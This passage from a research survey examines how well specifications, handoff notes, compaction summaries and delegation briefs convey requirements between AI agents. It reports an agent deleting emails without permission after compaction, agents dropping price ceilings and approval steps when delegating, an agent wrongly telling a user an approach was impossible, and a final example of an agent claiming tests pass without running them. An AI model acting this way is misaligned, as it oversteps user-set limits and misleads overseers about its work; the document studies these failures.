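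A model may recall the original code from training instead of working it out from the text it is given, which is a form of leakage. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, measured this by deleting the central module of a scientific package and asking models to rebuild it from the published paper, the README and the remaining code. The rebuilt modules had between 51% and 96% line similarity to the original, and the closest reproduced internal variable names. When Liu and colleagues renamed everything and removed references to the paper, similarity fell to between 3% and 44%, but no model's pass rate fell. The models had apparently recalled some of the code but didn't need to recall it to pass the tests, although this is tentative because each model had only one to three runs. Renaming is an easy control to add to any reconstruction test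 on public software.

Monperrus suggests testing a specification by giving it to two engineers or two models and checking that the results behave alike. Differences reveal an ambiguity, but AfterVibe's matching failures show that results may agree only because both implementers made the same assumption. The results therefore also need to be compared with the original.

### When models write formal specifications

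A formal specification defines in a logical language what a program must do, and a proof checker can confirm that an implementation satisfies it. The specification can be completely precise without prescribing the code. For example, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram, and the formal specification of the fix requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each of its sides. It does not specify how to compute the box. The actual implementation loops through the points and widens the limits.

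The example comes from *SWE-PROOF* (2026). Ma, Mikek and colleagues produced such specifications for 500 real software issues, then had Claude Opus 4.8 fix the issues with different kinds of help. The figures for formal specifications are averages over three proof systems.

| What the agent had besides the issue and the codebase | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
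| A formal specification it had to write itself | 84.8% |
| The locations to change | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 95.1% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The top row is a true floor, so a correct formal specification added about 10 points. Roughly 3 of those could come from showing the agent where to make the change. A specification that the agent wrote for itself added nothing, which fits the results on context files. The agent wrote it from the issue and the codebase, which it already had. The writer of the correct specifications could see the accepted fix and the hidden tests, so those specifications could settle questions that the issue left open.

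This creates a risk of leakage, and Ma, Mikek and colleagues check for it more strictly than AfterVibe does. They scan each specification for identifiers and file paths from the fix, then have a model try to reconstruct the exact fix from the specification alone. They reject the specification if the model succeeds, though they relaxed this rule for a few issues. In a reconstruction test, such a success would count in the text's favour, but here the specification is meant to lead to the right behaviour without revealing the particular code.

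They also had a model search for inputs on which a fix and the accepted one behaved differently, to find errors that the hidden tests had missed. Under this audit, the share of successful fixes fell from 85.0% to 58.2% without a specification, and from 97.8% to 80.0% with the English specification. For fixes based on a correct formal specification, the success rate fell by only about one point when they also had to come with a proof.

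The structured English version raised the success rate by 13 points on the tests and by 22 points under the audit. These figures don't support Ma, Mikek and colleagues' conclusion that structured English brings none of the improvement that a formal specification does. The comparison was also uneven. Agents with a formal specification could use a proof checker while they worked and only had to satisfy the specification. Agents with the English version had no checker and failed if their fix differed from the accepted one on any input the auditor found.

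When the model had only the issue and the codebase, 56% of its formal specifications passed a quality audit. The most common defect, in 42.5% of them, was that they covered only part of the behaviour the issue required. This is a lack of sufficiency in the sense used here, since everything in such a specification may be true, though Ma, Mikek and colleagues call it a failure of "faithfulness". A formal refund specification with this defect might define the "pending" status exactly but omit the 20-euro limit. A program could then be proved to satisfy the specification and still ask for approval of a 15-euro refund.

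## Continuing another agent's work from its handoff notes

Unlike most specifications, a handoff note describes unfinished work. Suppose the agent changing the refund program stops halfway. It has edited two files, one test fails, and it suspects that the payment company's server returns an error code missing from the documentation. A new agent, the executor, inherits the edited files and whatever the first agent wrote down. The first agent never reached the target, which is the finished change, so it had to guess which of its discoveries would matter.

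### Taking over an interrupted coding task

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) tests how much such notes help by interrupting a coding agent at up to three points as it works on each of 75 software issues from SWE-bench. The interruptions come after the agent's first change to the source code, after the first test result or similar check that follows, and after its first change in response to a failed check. All 75 runs reached the first two points and 31 reached the third, for a total of 181 handoff points.

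At each point, they froze the project's files and had a fresh agent continue with either the files alone or the files and one of three records of the first agent's work. The raw trace was the complete log of the first agent's commands, edits and results. The summary was free prose that a model wrote from that log. The structured notes had fixed fields, some of which software filled in with facts such as the changed files and the latest test command. A model filled in the rest, including what was still uncertain and what to do next. In all four conditions, the agent also saw the original issue and an instruction to check any notes against the files.

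The first agent in the main experiment was always Qwen3.6-27B, and three mid-sized open models took over from it. KC and Budathoki counted each executor action and each tool result as one event.

| What the executor received | Qwen: solved | Qwen: median events | Gemma: solved | Gemma: median events | Devstral: solved | Devstral: median events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 42.5% | 49 | 34.3% | 175 |
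| Files and raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 21 | 49.2% | 73 |
| Files and summary | 51.4% | 53 | 44.2% | 33 | 43.6% | 123 |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 43.6% | 39 | 44.8% | 125 |

Every account of the first agent's work reduced the median number of events, by between 20% and 59%. Executors with only the files had to work out why the code had changed and often reran the first agent's tests. KC and Budathoki call this extra work "handoff debt". The raw trace made the first prompt about 12 times as long but halved the total text the executor read, because the executor needed fewer steps.

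The recovered share can also be applied to effort. With the files alone as the floor and the raw trace as the ceiling, the same summaries gave Qwen 79% of the possible saving in effort, Gemma 57% and Devstral 51%. Qwen might have benefited from reading notes in its own style. But Devstral's share was also 51% when it took over from another Devstral agent, so there is no sign that Devstral benefits in this way.

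The notes had a smaller and less consistent effect on the number of issues solved. The raw trace raised it significantly for all three executors. The two kinds of notes raised it significantly only for Devstral, and much of that gain came from not breaking finished work. At 61 of the 181 handoff points, the first agent's code already passed the official tests, and the executor only had to leave it working. Devstral broke 14 of these with only the files and one with the summary, which accounts for 13 of the 17 extra issues it solved with the summary. At the 110 points where the task was unfinished and nothing else was broken, the summary raised its successes only from 15 to 18.

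### Which format works best

KC and Budathoki conclude that the best format depends on the executor. Their solved rates are weak evidence for this, because the summary and the structured notes never differ by more than two solved issues out of 181. Individual cases show how each format can fail. In one issue from the documentation tool Sphinx, only the structured notes led to a solution, because they identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubt about the first agent's partial fix. In an issue from the testing tool pytest, the raw trace and the summary led to solutions, but the structured notes failed because they left it unclear whether the first agent's change had passed its tests.

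*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The researchers wrote 739 synthetic tasks that begin partway through a conversation, a series of tool calls or a report on coding work. Six executors received either the end of the transcript or a structured note of the same length that listed facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. The structured note raised the average score of five executors and lowered that of the sixth, Kimi K2, which gained 6 points on conversations but lost 9 on tool use. All six executors scored higher with the note on only 48 of the 739 tasks.

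Li and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 other accounts of the same work. The table shows how often it met every requirement of a task.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| End of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured note | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| Statement of the correct current state | 85.3% |

The last row gives the executor privileged information about the answer, so it is not a fair target for a note. The 27-point gap between it and the full history is still informative. The history contains what the executor needs, but the executor has to work out which decisions still hold and which actions are complete. A note can therefore do more than save space if its writer works this out correctly. (The gap is probably too large, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks that a model could do when it had enough information.)

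An executor can make mistakes even with a good note. In one task, the note recorded that the first agent had already updated a customer's address, but two of the six executors updated it again. An examiner who looked only at the repeated action might wrongly blame the note's writer.

### Measuring effort as well as success

KC and Budathoki found no clear evidence that notes helped Qwen or Gemma solve more issues, but with notes these executors needed between a fifth and almost a half fewer events. Counting only solved issues would have missed this benefit. Smékal's shortened specifications had a similarly hidden drawback.

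*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Shuyu Liu, 2026) shows how many more lookups an agent can make when it loses part of its context. The agent had 24 turns to complete ten planning tasks whose constraints it could discover only by trying things. Software deleted the oldest turns to cut the agent's context to a fifth of its full length. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the tasks with the shortened context and 80% with the full one, which was not a significant difference, but its calls to look up information rose from 21.0 to 63.9 per run.

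Missing information seems to have caused the extra calls. In a similar run with a DeepSeek model, restoring the deleted facts that the agent could have looked up again cut its tool calls from 72.9 to 35.8. A summary of the observed facts, no longer than the shortened history, also kept the number of calls close to that with the full context. The increase didn't appear in a second environment, where the agent could observe the relevant state directly, so the number of extra calls depends on how hard the missing information is to recover.

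Effort can't replace success as a measure, though, because an executor that wrongly treats the task as finished will stop early and use very few events.

### Worlds with hidden rules

None of these experiments can establish what the writer knew. If the refund note omits the undocumented error code, the first agent may have missed the code, or it may have noticed it and failed to mention it. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) tried to separate these cases by building 56 small text-based worlds whose rules the examiner fully knows.

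In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how the player must set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the player has first made one further move. A player who doesn't complete the operation within three moves loses that life. Four completed operations reach the goal. None of these rules appear on the screen. Progress is shown only by a row of five marks that light up, and the score for a life is the highest mark reached.

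The rules stay the same in every life, but each life starts with a different layout and settings, so a memorized sequence of moves is almost useless to the next player. The objects have invented names, so a model can't recall the rules from its training. Each world has five to eight rules, and its designer wrote a note that states all of them in at most 300 characters.

Liu accepted a world only if a fairly weak model usually reached the goal with the designer's note and rarely without it. Across the 56 worlds, that model succeeded in 95.8% of lives with the note and 0.6% without. So the rules fit within the limit, and a model that knows them can act on them.

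Liu then compared six conditions. For the four that ran eight lives in sequence, the score is the average over lives five to eight. The table shows results for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol.

| Condition | What the player has from earlier lives | Average, all 56 worlds | Average, ten worst worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo (S) | Nothing | 1.96 | – |
| Relay (R) | A 300-character note, written from the previous note and one life | 3.77 | 1.65 |
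| Compaction relay (C) | A 300-character note, written with access to the record of every earlier life | 4.16 | 3.47 |
| Record relay (F) | The record of every earlier life, with no note | – | 4.29 |
| Memory (M) | Its own full history, because one agent plays all eight lives | 4.41 | 4.24 |
| Oracle (O) | The designer's note | 4.96 | – |

The relay is the ordinary handoff. Eight agents play one life each, and each passes a short note to the next. The *handoff loss* is the memory score minus the relay score, M − R. As a share of what the memory agent gained from experience, the loss for gpt-6.1-sol is

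(M − R) / (M − S) = (4.41 − 3.77) / (4.41 − 1.96) = 0.64 / 2.45 = 26%

The notes had a recovered share of 74%, with Solo as the floor and Memory as the ceiling. All six models that Liu tested lost between 19% and 48%. For four of them, a chain of eight agents did about as well as a single agent after four lives.

### Where the loss comes from

The relay differs from the memory condition in three ways. A new agent plays each life, the past has to fit into 300 characters, and each writer works from an earlier note instead of the original evidence. The other two chains change these one at a time, so the loss divides exactly into three parts:

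M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The first part is the cost of changing the agent, the second is the cost of compressing the record once, and the third is the cost of compressing it repeatedly. On the ten worlds where gpt-6.1-sol lost most, the sum is

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Changing the agent caused no measurable loss. Repeated compression accounted for 1.82 of the 2.59 marks lost, so writing each note from the full record recovered 70% of the loss without making the notes longer. The recovery was 82% for gpt-6-astra, the strongest model, but only 40% for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra, which lost about as many marks from a single compression as from repeated compression.

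The figures of 70% and 82% are probably somewhat too high. Liu chose the ten worlds for their large losses, which may be partly due to unlucky relay runs. New runs under a different condition would then look better even if access to the record made no difference. The 82% also treats the memory agent's performance as the ceiling, but gpt-6-astra's fresh agents did better than that with the record. If their performance is the ceiling instead, writing from the record recovered about 60%.

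The result for all 56 worlds avoids the selection problem. Across these worlds, access to the record raised gpt-6.1-sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 61% of its loss. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 0.15 to 0.64 marks, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain.

### Not knowing and not saying

Liu also graded the notes one rule at a time. A separate model read each note and answered a multiple-choice question about each rule. One option was "the note does not say", so each rule counted as right, wrong or absent. Two such readers agreed on 91% of their judgements.

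A rule could still be missing from the notes because the writer didn't know it or because the writer didn't mention it. The compaction relay helps to distinguish these cases because it changes only what the writer can see, while the length limit, the request and the next player stay the same. On 12 worlds, including the ten worst, access to the record raised the share of rules that gpt-6.1-sol's later notes stated correctly from 24% to 47%. If the writers had already known the rules and left them out, this access should have made little difference.

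Changing the instructions did much less. On the ten worst worlds, the ordinary request led to a score of 1.65. Asking the writer to revise the inherited note raised this to 1.98, while asking instead for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open lowered it to 1.57. Longer notes helped, with a score of 3.83 at 1,500 characters. Liu attributes this to longer notes having room for observations that the writer can't yet interpret. In the world with the dials, one player might see a life end three moves after pressing a button, and another might see the operation fail with the wrong dial settings. A later player could combine these observations only if both were still in the note.

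The history of individual rules fits this explanation. When one of gpt-6.1-sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time, but when a note left a rule out, the next one added it only 14% of the time. Wrong statements were rare, but they were more likely to be carried over than corrected. The chains lost almost nothing in worlds that a single agent could solve within two lives, where one agent could often work out the rules before writing its note.

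The evidence that writers "did not know" is still indirect, because Liu tested the notes, not the writers. Even with the full record, writers stated only about half the rules correctly, while agents that played directly from the record did better than agents that played from those notes. An agent may be able to copy moves that worked earlier without knowing how to state the rule behind them. A more direct test would be to ask each writer the multiple-choice questions just before it writes its note.

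### Chains of people

Liu based the relay on an experiment with people. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives per game. Before each game, they read a message from the previous player, and afterwards they could edit it for the next player. They earned a bonus that depended partly on how well that next player did.

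The first players completed almost 20 levels over the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more. In most games, the average chain reached the same level as people who played alone with unlimited lives, and used roughly the same total number of lives. Tessler and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between the two groups' learning curves across games. This is weaker evidence, because the correlation would be just as high if the chains were slower by the same proportion in every game.

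The messages helped chains recover when a player did badly. Sometimes a player failed the first level of a game that the previous player had finished. Players who did badly tended to change the message less, so the useful advice often survived and the next player could finish the game again. Messages grew from a median of two sentences to six, but length alone didn't predict the next player's success. The best predictors were specific statements about how the game worked or what to do.

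These results don't show that people are better than models at handing over knowledge. People had no 300-character limit, and each new player started the same game from its first level, so a message could describe a route as well as a rule. Many of Liu's worlds also take more than one life to understand. The editable message is unlikely to explain much of the difference, since asking gpt-6.1-sol to revise the inherited note helped only slightly. The solo players were also a separate group who restarted from the last level they had reached, and unlimited lives may have encouraged them to take more risks. Liu suggests having people play the 56 worlds, which would allow a fair comparison.

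### From synthetic worlds to real work

Liu doesn't claim that losses of the same size would occur in software engineering. Liu's worlds have a handful of fixed rules, and their invented names prevent the executor from using general knowledge. In a real project, the executor can also examine what the first agent produced. Executors without notes solved 34% to 46% of the issues in KC and Budathoki's experiment, whereas a player without a note almost never reached the goal in Liu's worlds. Real projects may lose less because the files preserve much of the progress, or more because 300 characters can't hold everything that matters about a large program.

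The remedy may also be harder to apply here. A writer can read the whole record of eight short lives, but agents often write handoff notes because the record has become too long to read at once.

### What context compaction drops

Something like Liu's relay happens inside many long coding sessions. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can read at once. As a session approaches that limit, the software running the agent replaces the older history with a summary, a step developers call *context compaction*. This happens many times in a long session, and each new summary is based partly on the last one.

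Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, tested compaction as a handoff. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, stopped one successful run of each partway through, and had 12 models compress its history to about a tenth of its length. The same executor then continued from each summary, taking no more actions than the original run had needed from that point. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best writer.

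These scores mean little without a baseline. Chen and colleagues measured one for the coding tasks by giving the executor the partly edited files without a summary.

| Point at which the run stopped | Coding, files only | Coding, files and summary | Web research, summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.7% | 64.0% | 52.9% |
| 50% | 58.1% | 72.7% | 42.6% |
| 75% | 71.9% | 86.1% | 34.6% |

The average summary added nothing early in a coding task and about 14 points later. If the ceiling is 100%, the summaries at the last handoff point recovered about half of what was missing. The true ceiling is probably lower, because even an agent with the full history might need a few more actions than the original run. In web research, nearly everything the agent has learned is in its history, so later summaries have more information to preserve and can omit more of it.

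Chen and colleagues found two common kinds of failure. When a summary omitted something, the executor often repeated work until it ran out of actions. When a summary presented a tentative finding as settled, the executor tended to stop too early. The second kind of failure comes from a false claim that affects the result, unlike many false claims in reports.

Compaction can also lose a decision. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, found a session in which an agent had worked out how to do exactly what the user wanted but had not started building it. After compaction, the agent built a workaround and told the user that the original approach was impossible. They restarted the session many times from just before that point. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. Their compaction method, which keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible prose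 word for word, preserved the plan about twice as often as the standard summary.

The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the standard summarizer doesn't see. The agent therefore knew something that was missing from the summary, which was not true of most of the losses in Liu's worlds. This is a single case, and the researchers designed the winning method, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

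Instructions about how to work are especially likely to be lost in a handoff. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. It obeyed in all 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards. The compaction summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions only to 13, so part of the problem was that the agent ignored an instruction it had read.

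In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted such instructions into long conversations, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. A small model that copied the user's instructions into a separate list kept more than 90%. The researchers also measured the effect on behaviour with a formula equivalent to the recovered share. The floor was how often a model behaved as required without the instruction, and the ceiling was how often it did so when the instruction came right after the summary.

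The loss seems to be smaller in ordinary use. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of the user's requirements. The summaries lost 6% of those describing what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models, and they lengthened some histories by joining many separate conversations. A summarizer could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date.

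Repeated compaction made summaries less complete, much as repeated editing degraded the documents in the study by Laban and colleagues. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild programs under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth about two. Yet for the two models with the largest context windows that compacted regularly, more frequent compaction had no measurable effect on task scores. The agents could recover their progress from the files, and the tests didn't check whether they had followed the rules. Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult. This didn't improve scores, so keeping the record may help only if the next writer has to read it.

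An examiner therefore has to test such instructions separately. Suppose the developer told the first agent not to touch the shop's accounting code, and the handoff note omits that instruction. The executor could rewrite that code and still pass every refund test. Checking which files the executor changed would reveal the omission.

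## Briefs that one agent writes for another

When a coordinating agent splits a job among other agents, it tells each one what to do in a message called a brief. A brief resembles a specification and, unlike a handoff note, is written before anyone has started the work. The coordinator is the writer, the agent that receives the brief is the executor, and the hidden context is whatever the coordinator has read, including the user's instructions.

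The executor may see little besides the brief. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for writing machine-checked proofs in which a sub-agent can't read the coordinator's conversation and works only from the instructions, notes and files it receives. The notes can list statements already known to be false, so that the sub-agent doesn't try to prove them. In another system, *AOrchestra* (2026), the brief has required fields for the task instruction and the choice of model, but the field for context from earlier attempts is optional. A coordinator can therefore send a valid brief that leaves out everything it learned from those attempts.

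Benchmarks of delegation don't necessarily test the brief. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores whether a main agent delegates when it should and chooses suitable sub-agents, so a well-chosen delegation counts as correct even if its brief lacks a fact the sub-agent needs.

### A brief with one missing rule

Suppose the developer at the online shop gives the refund change to a coordinator, which assigns the connection with the payment company to another agent. The brief reads: "Write the function that sends a refund to the payment server. If the server does not answer, try twice more, then save the refund's status." The coordinator knows that the status must be "pending" because the developer explained about the alarming email, but it left that requirement out of the brief. A hidden test cuts the connection and checks the saved status.

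If a brief doesn't say how to mark an operation that the program has given up on, the executor will probably guess from convention and mark it "failed", as many programs do. The test exposes the omission if the developer wanted a different status, but the same guess would pass if the developer wanted "failed".

The executor can also search the files. If an older part of the program marks bank transfers "pending" when the bank doesn't answer, the executor might copy that rule, and the refund function would work even though the brief contributed nothing to this detail. The floor would measure how often the files alone are enough. Searching can mislead the executor too, for example if it finds an old refund function that used "failed".

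The receiving agent can instead ask a question. As with the refund page, the reply "pending" lets the test pass but leaves the brief incomplete, so an examiner grading the brief has to record the question as an omission.

*π-Bench* (2026) partly separates these outcomes in its scoring. In its 100 tasks, a simulated user makes a vague request and holds back several requirements. A requirement counts as "completed" if the agent satisfies it unprompted, "inferred" if the agent asks about it, and "provided" if the user has to volunteer it. The proactivity score is the share of requirements that were completed or inferred. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 67%. Equal credit for acting and asking makes sense for a personal assistant, but a test of a brief has to count them separately. The examiner would also have to check the executor's log to see whether a "completed" requirement came from the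 brief, the files or a guess.

### What briefs omit and what they get wrong

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an indirect estimate of how much a coordinator would omit if it passed on only the user's request. The paper analyses a benchmark of 1,899 tasks, each with a short request and a long document that defines unfamiliar rules. One request is to log anomalies in a stream of events. The accompanying document adds that if an event number is missing, the log must contain the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning".

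The benchmark has 31,592 marking criteria, and 55.4% of them check such local rules. Only 23.3% of the local rules could be inferred from the request alone, although 95.5% could be traced to the material the model received. A brief that only repeated the request would therefore leave out about three quarters of them. Nobody in this study wrote a brief for another agent, so it did not measure how much coordinators actually omit.

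An executor can break a rule even when it has the rule in writing. When Zhong and colleagues asked a model to list the rules, its lists covered 94.4% of the relevant marking criteria, so the rules aren't especially hard to find. But when GPT-5.1 first wrote such a list and then checked and repaired its answer against it, the share of tasks on which it met every criterion rose only from 22.6% to 28.1%.

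Coordinators also add incorrect information. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models factual questions about several items at once, such as the release years of five titles. In one setup, a single agent searched the web. In another, a coordinator without web access wrote a brief about each item for an executor, which ran the same model and could search.

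The request didn't say that the titles were all books, and GPT-5 usually filled in the missing detail. When it had to delegate, 93% of these additions were correct for books published before its training data ended, but only 6% for books from 2026. For *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, it asked the executor for the release year of a song with the same name. The executor did what the brief asked and correctly answered 2015, so only a comparison with what the user wanted would reveal the error.

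Searching didn't always correct the mistake. The brief for another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, called it a film. The executor came across the novel three times in its search results and still guessed 1913.

Limits on what an agent may do can also change when one agent briefs another. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. When agents delegated subtasks, they frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened constraints such as price ceilings and approval steps. A test that checks only whether the executor bought the right item would miss a dropped price ceiling whenever the item happened to cost less than the ceiling.

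It is harder to say how often briefs fail. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures in 1,642 logs from seven systems into 14 types. Agents disobeyed the task specification in 11.8% of the failures, proceeded on an assumption instead of asking in 6.8%, and withheld information in only 0.85%. The last figure is weak evidence that briefs are complete, because an omission leaves no mark in a log and the labeler has to notice that one agent knew something another needed. The models are also old (GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, for example).

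Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, used the same logs to estimate the failure rate of a single brief. The labels apply to whole runs, and a run can contain many briefs. If q is the chance that one brief goes wrong, h is the number of briefs, and α is the chance of a failure that doesn't depend on that number, then

P(a run contains a failure) = 1 − (1 − α)(1 − q)ʰ

The best fit gave a q of 6.1%, or about one brief in sixteen. With 17 briefs in a run and an α of zero, 66% of runs would contain at least one failed brief. The estimate is shaky because it rests largely on one system and counts every kind of misunderstanding between agents as a failed brief. Rong He obtained 2.3%, or about one in 43, with a narrower set of labels.

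### Noticing that a decision is missing

An executor can ask about an omission only if it notices it. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IdeaAmbig* with 660 research plans, each with one decision missing, ambiguous or contradictory. In one plan, an unclear definition of "activated parameters" leaves the size of a comparison network unspecified. They took 163 of the gaps from problems people reported when trying to use or reproduce published methods, and created the other 497 each by altering one detail in a complete plan.

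The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 9.6% on the real gaps. This score understates the model's ability to find gaps, because a gap counted only if the model also put it in the right category and subcategory. When Ma, Zhao and colleagues asked only for a description, the model found 40.5% of the gaps. That figure is more relevant to an executor, which can ask about a gap without classifying it, but the model still missed most of them.

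The model wrote an adequate request for clarification in 80.6% of cases when it was told what was missing, but in only 13.6% when it wasn't. Telling an executor to "ask if anything is unclear" may therefore achieve little.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found similar behavior in the agents they studied. Whether an agent contacted the colleague who held a missing document depended mostly on whether the task named that document. When it didn't, agents often wrote the report without the document. When asked about files they didn't have, some agents said so, while others answered from assumptions without mentioning that the files were missing.

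Ma, Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens when a model goes ahead with an incomplete plan. For 20 of the altered plans, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a full specification and then the code, either from the plan as it stood or with the missing information supplied.

| Share of the 20 programs | Incomplete plan | Missing information supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Ran | 70% | 95% |
| Passed all tests | 45% | 85% |
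| Implemented the intended detail | 30% | 90% |

At least eight of the programs written from incomplete plans ran but did not do what the plan's author intended. The experiment is small, and the researchers themselves created the gaps in the plans. But Ma, Zhao and colleagues found similar gaps in seven of 24 model-written proposals that other researchers had selected for implementation.

### What completion rates measure

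*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had models implement research ideas written by models. One set of ideas was meant to improve GRPO, a method for training a model to reason, and the other to speed up the training of a small language model called nanoGPT. An idea counted as completed if its experiment produced a valid result other than zero. If code can run without following the idea it was meant to implement, a high completion rate is weak evidence that the ideas were clear.

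| Ideas written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Completed by Sonnet | Completed by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving GRPO | 84% | 42% |
| Speeding up nanoGPT | 90% | 78% |

The ideas were the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the executor. Sonnet may have understood its own shorthand better than GPT-5 did, or GPT-5 may have been worse at producing working code in this setup. GPT-5 also completed fewer of its own ideas than Sonnet did of its own, which supports the second explanation. Having Sonnet implement GPT-5's ideas would help distinguish the two explanations.

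The completion rates also depend on how many retries are allowed and how difficult the ideas are. The executor drafted ten versions of each code change, could revise a faulty one twice, and used the first that fitted the existing code. When Si and colleagues trained a model to write ideas that produced good results, it settled on a few that were easy to implement. A model could also raise its completion rate by choosing easier ideas, without describing them more clearly.

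The rates show that the executor could turn the text into a working experiment of some kind. To find out whether the text conveyed the idea, an examiner would have to check whether the experiment makes the specific change the text describes, as Ma, Zhao and colleagues did.

### Two agents whose code must fit together

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested briefs for two agents at once. Each agent wrote half of the methods (functions) of the same Python class, a unit of code whose methods share data. Neither could see the other's work or the code that sets up the shared data. One was told to always store data in lists, and the other to always use dictionaries, which store each item under a key. If one half saves records in a list and the other looks them up by key, the class breaks even though each half is reasonable on its own.

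Chacón Sartori removed detail in three steps from the specifications of 51 classes, and compared a pair of agents with a single agent that could see the setup code and did not have the pair's instructions.

| What the specification contained | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions and examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions | 77.8% | 43.0% |
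| Simplified descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Names and parameters of the methods only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

When a specification said to add a job to the "job_listings list", both agents tended to use a list, regardless of their instructions. When it said only "Publish positions", each followed its own preference. The single agent still passed more than half of the tests with the least detailed specification, because it could see the setup code and guess a lot from the names.

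A further experiment separated the effect of hiding the setup code from the effect of dividing the work. With full specifications, hiding the code lowered the score by 7 points for one agent and 12 for two. Using two agents instead of one lowered it by 18 points when the code was visible and 22 when it was hidden.

The loss from dividing the work may come largely from the agents' opposing instructions. Chacón Sartori rules this out because the loss remained when both agents saw the same setup code, but they still had those instructions. A pair of agents without them would be a better comparison.

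In another experiment, a third agent merged halves written from the barest specification. Its classes passed 52.7% of the tests when it had only that specification, and 88.9% when it had the full one. A list of conflicts between the halves didn't help. Chacón Sartori takes these results as evidence that a full specification is enough to repair the damage. But a single agent starting from scratch did about as well with the same full specification (88.3%), so the merging agent may have rewritten the class rather than merging the halves.

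### Varying the hidden requirement

The opposing instructions are still useful as a control. Without them, two copies of the same model might both choose lists by default, and their halves would fit together even though the specification never mentioned a data structure. The failed AfterVibe rebuilds that closely resembled each other may be another example of shared defaults.

An examiner can expose a shared default by changing the requirement between trials. Suppose the developer tells the coordinator to use "failed" in a third of the trials, "pending" in another third and "on hold" in the rest. The files and the rest of the conversation stay the same, and the coordinator writes a new brief each time. Two fresh executors then build the refund function, and both choose "failed" unless the brief says otherwise.

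| Trials | Executors agree with each other | Executors meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement always "failed", brief omits it | 100% | 100% |
| Requirement varies, brief omits it | 100% | 33% |
| Requirement varies, brief states it | 100% | 100% |

Agreement is perfect in every row, so we can't use it to judge the brief. A requirement that never changes carries no information, while one chosen at random from three equally likely options carries about 1.6 bits. The executors can meet the second kind every time only if they receive that information.

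A coordinator might also mention the status only when it isn't "failed". Executors that default to "failed" would then meet the requirement every time, so the short brief would be sufficient for them. An executor with a different default would go wrong whenever the brief omitted the status. To detect this, the examiner also has to vary the executors' defaults, by using different models or giving them opposing preferences as Chacón Sartori did.

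Another check is to swap briefs between trials. If an executor in a "failed" trial receives the brief from a "pending" trial and saves "pending", it is following the brief. Zhong and colleagues similarly gave a model lists of rules from the wrong tasks. It scored lower than it did with no list, so the correct lists helped because of their content and not just because the model had a list.

The questions Stojanovska and colleagues used varied in a similar way, because the models could know the older facts but not the newer ones. On facts from before the models' training data ended, delegation and a single agent both averaged 77% correct. On later facts, the single agent scored 75% and delegation 66%. Bad briefs probably explain only part of that gap, since executors also failed to report web pages they couldn't open. A test with only the older facts would have shown no loss of accuracy from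 delegating.

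## Reports that agents write about their own work

Suppose an agent makes a small change to the online shop's program and reports, "I raised the retry limit from 3 to 5 and all tests pass." It did raise the limit, but it never ran the tests. A fresh agent with this report and the old program can make the same change and produce an identical program. The report therefore passes the reconstruction test, even though the first agent had no basis for saying that the tests pass.

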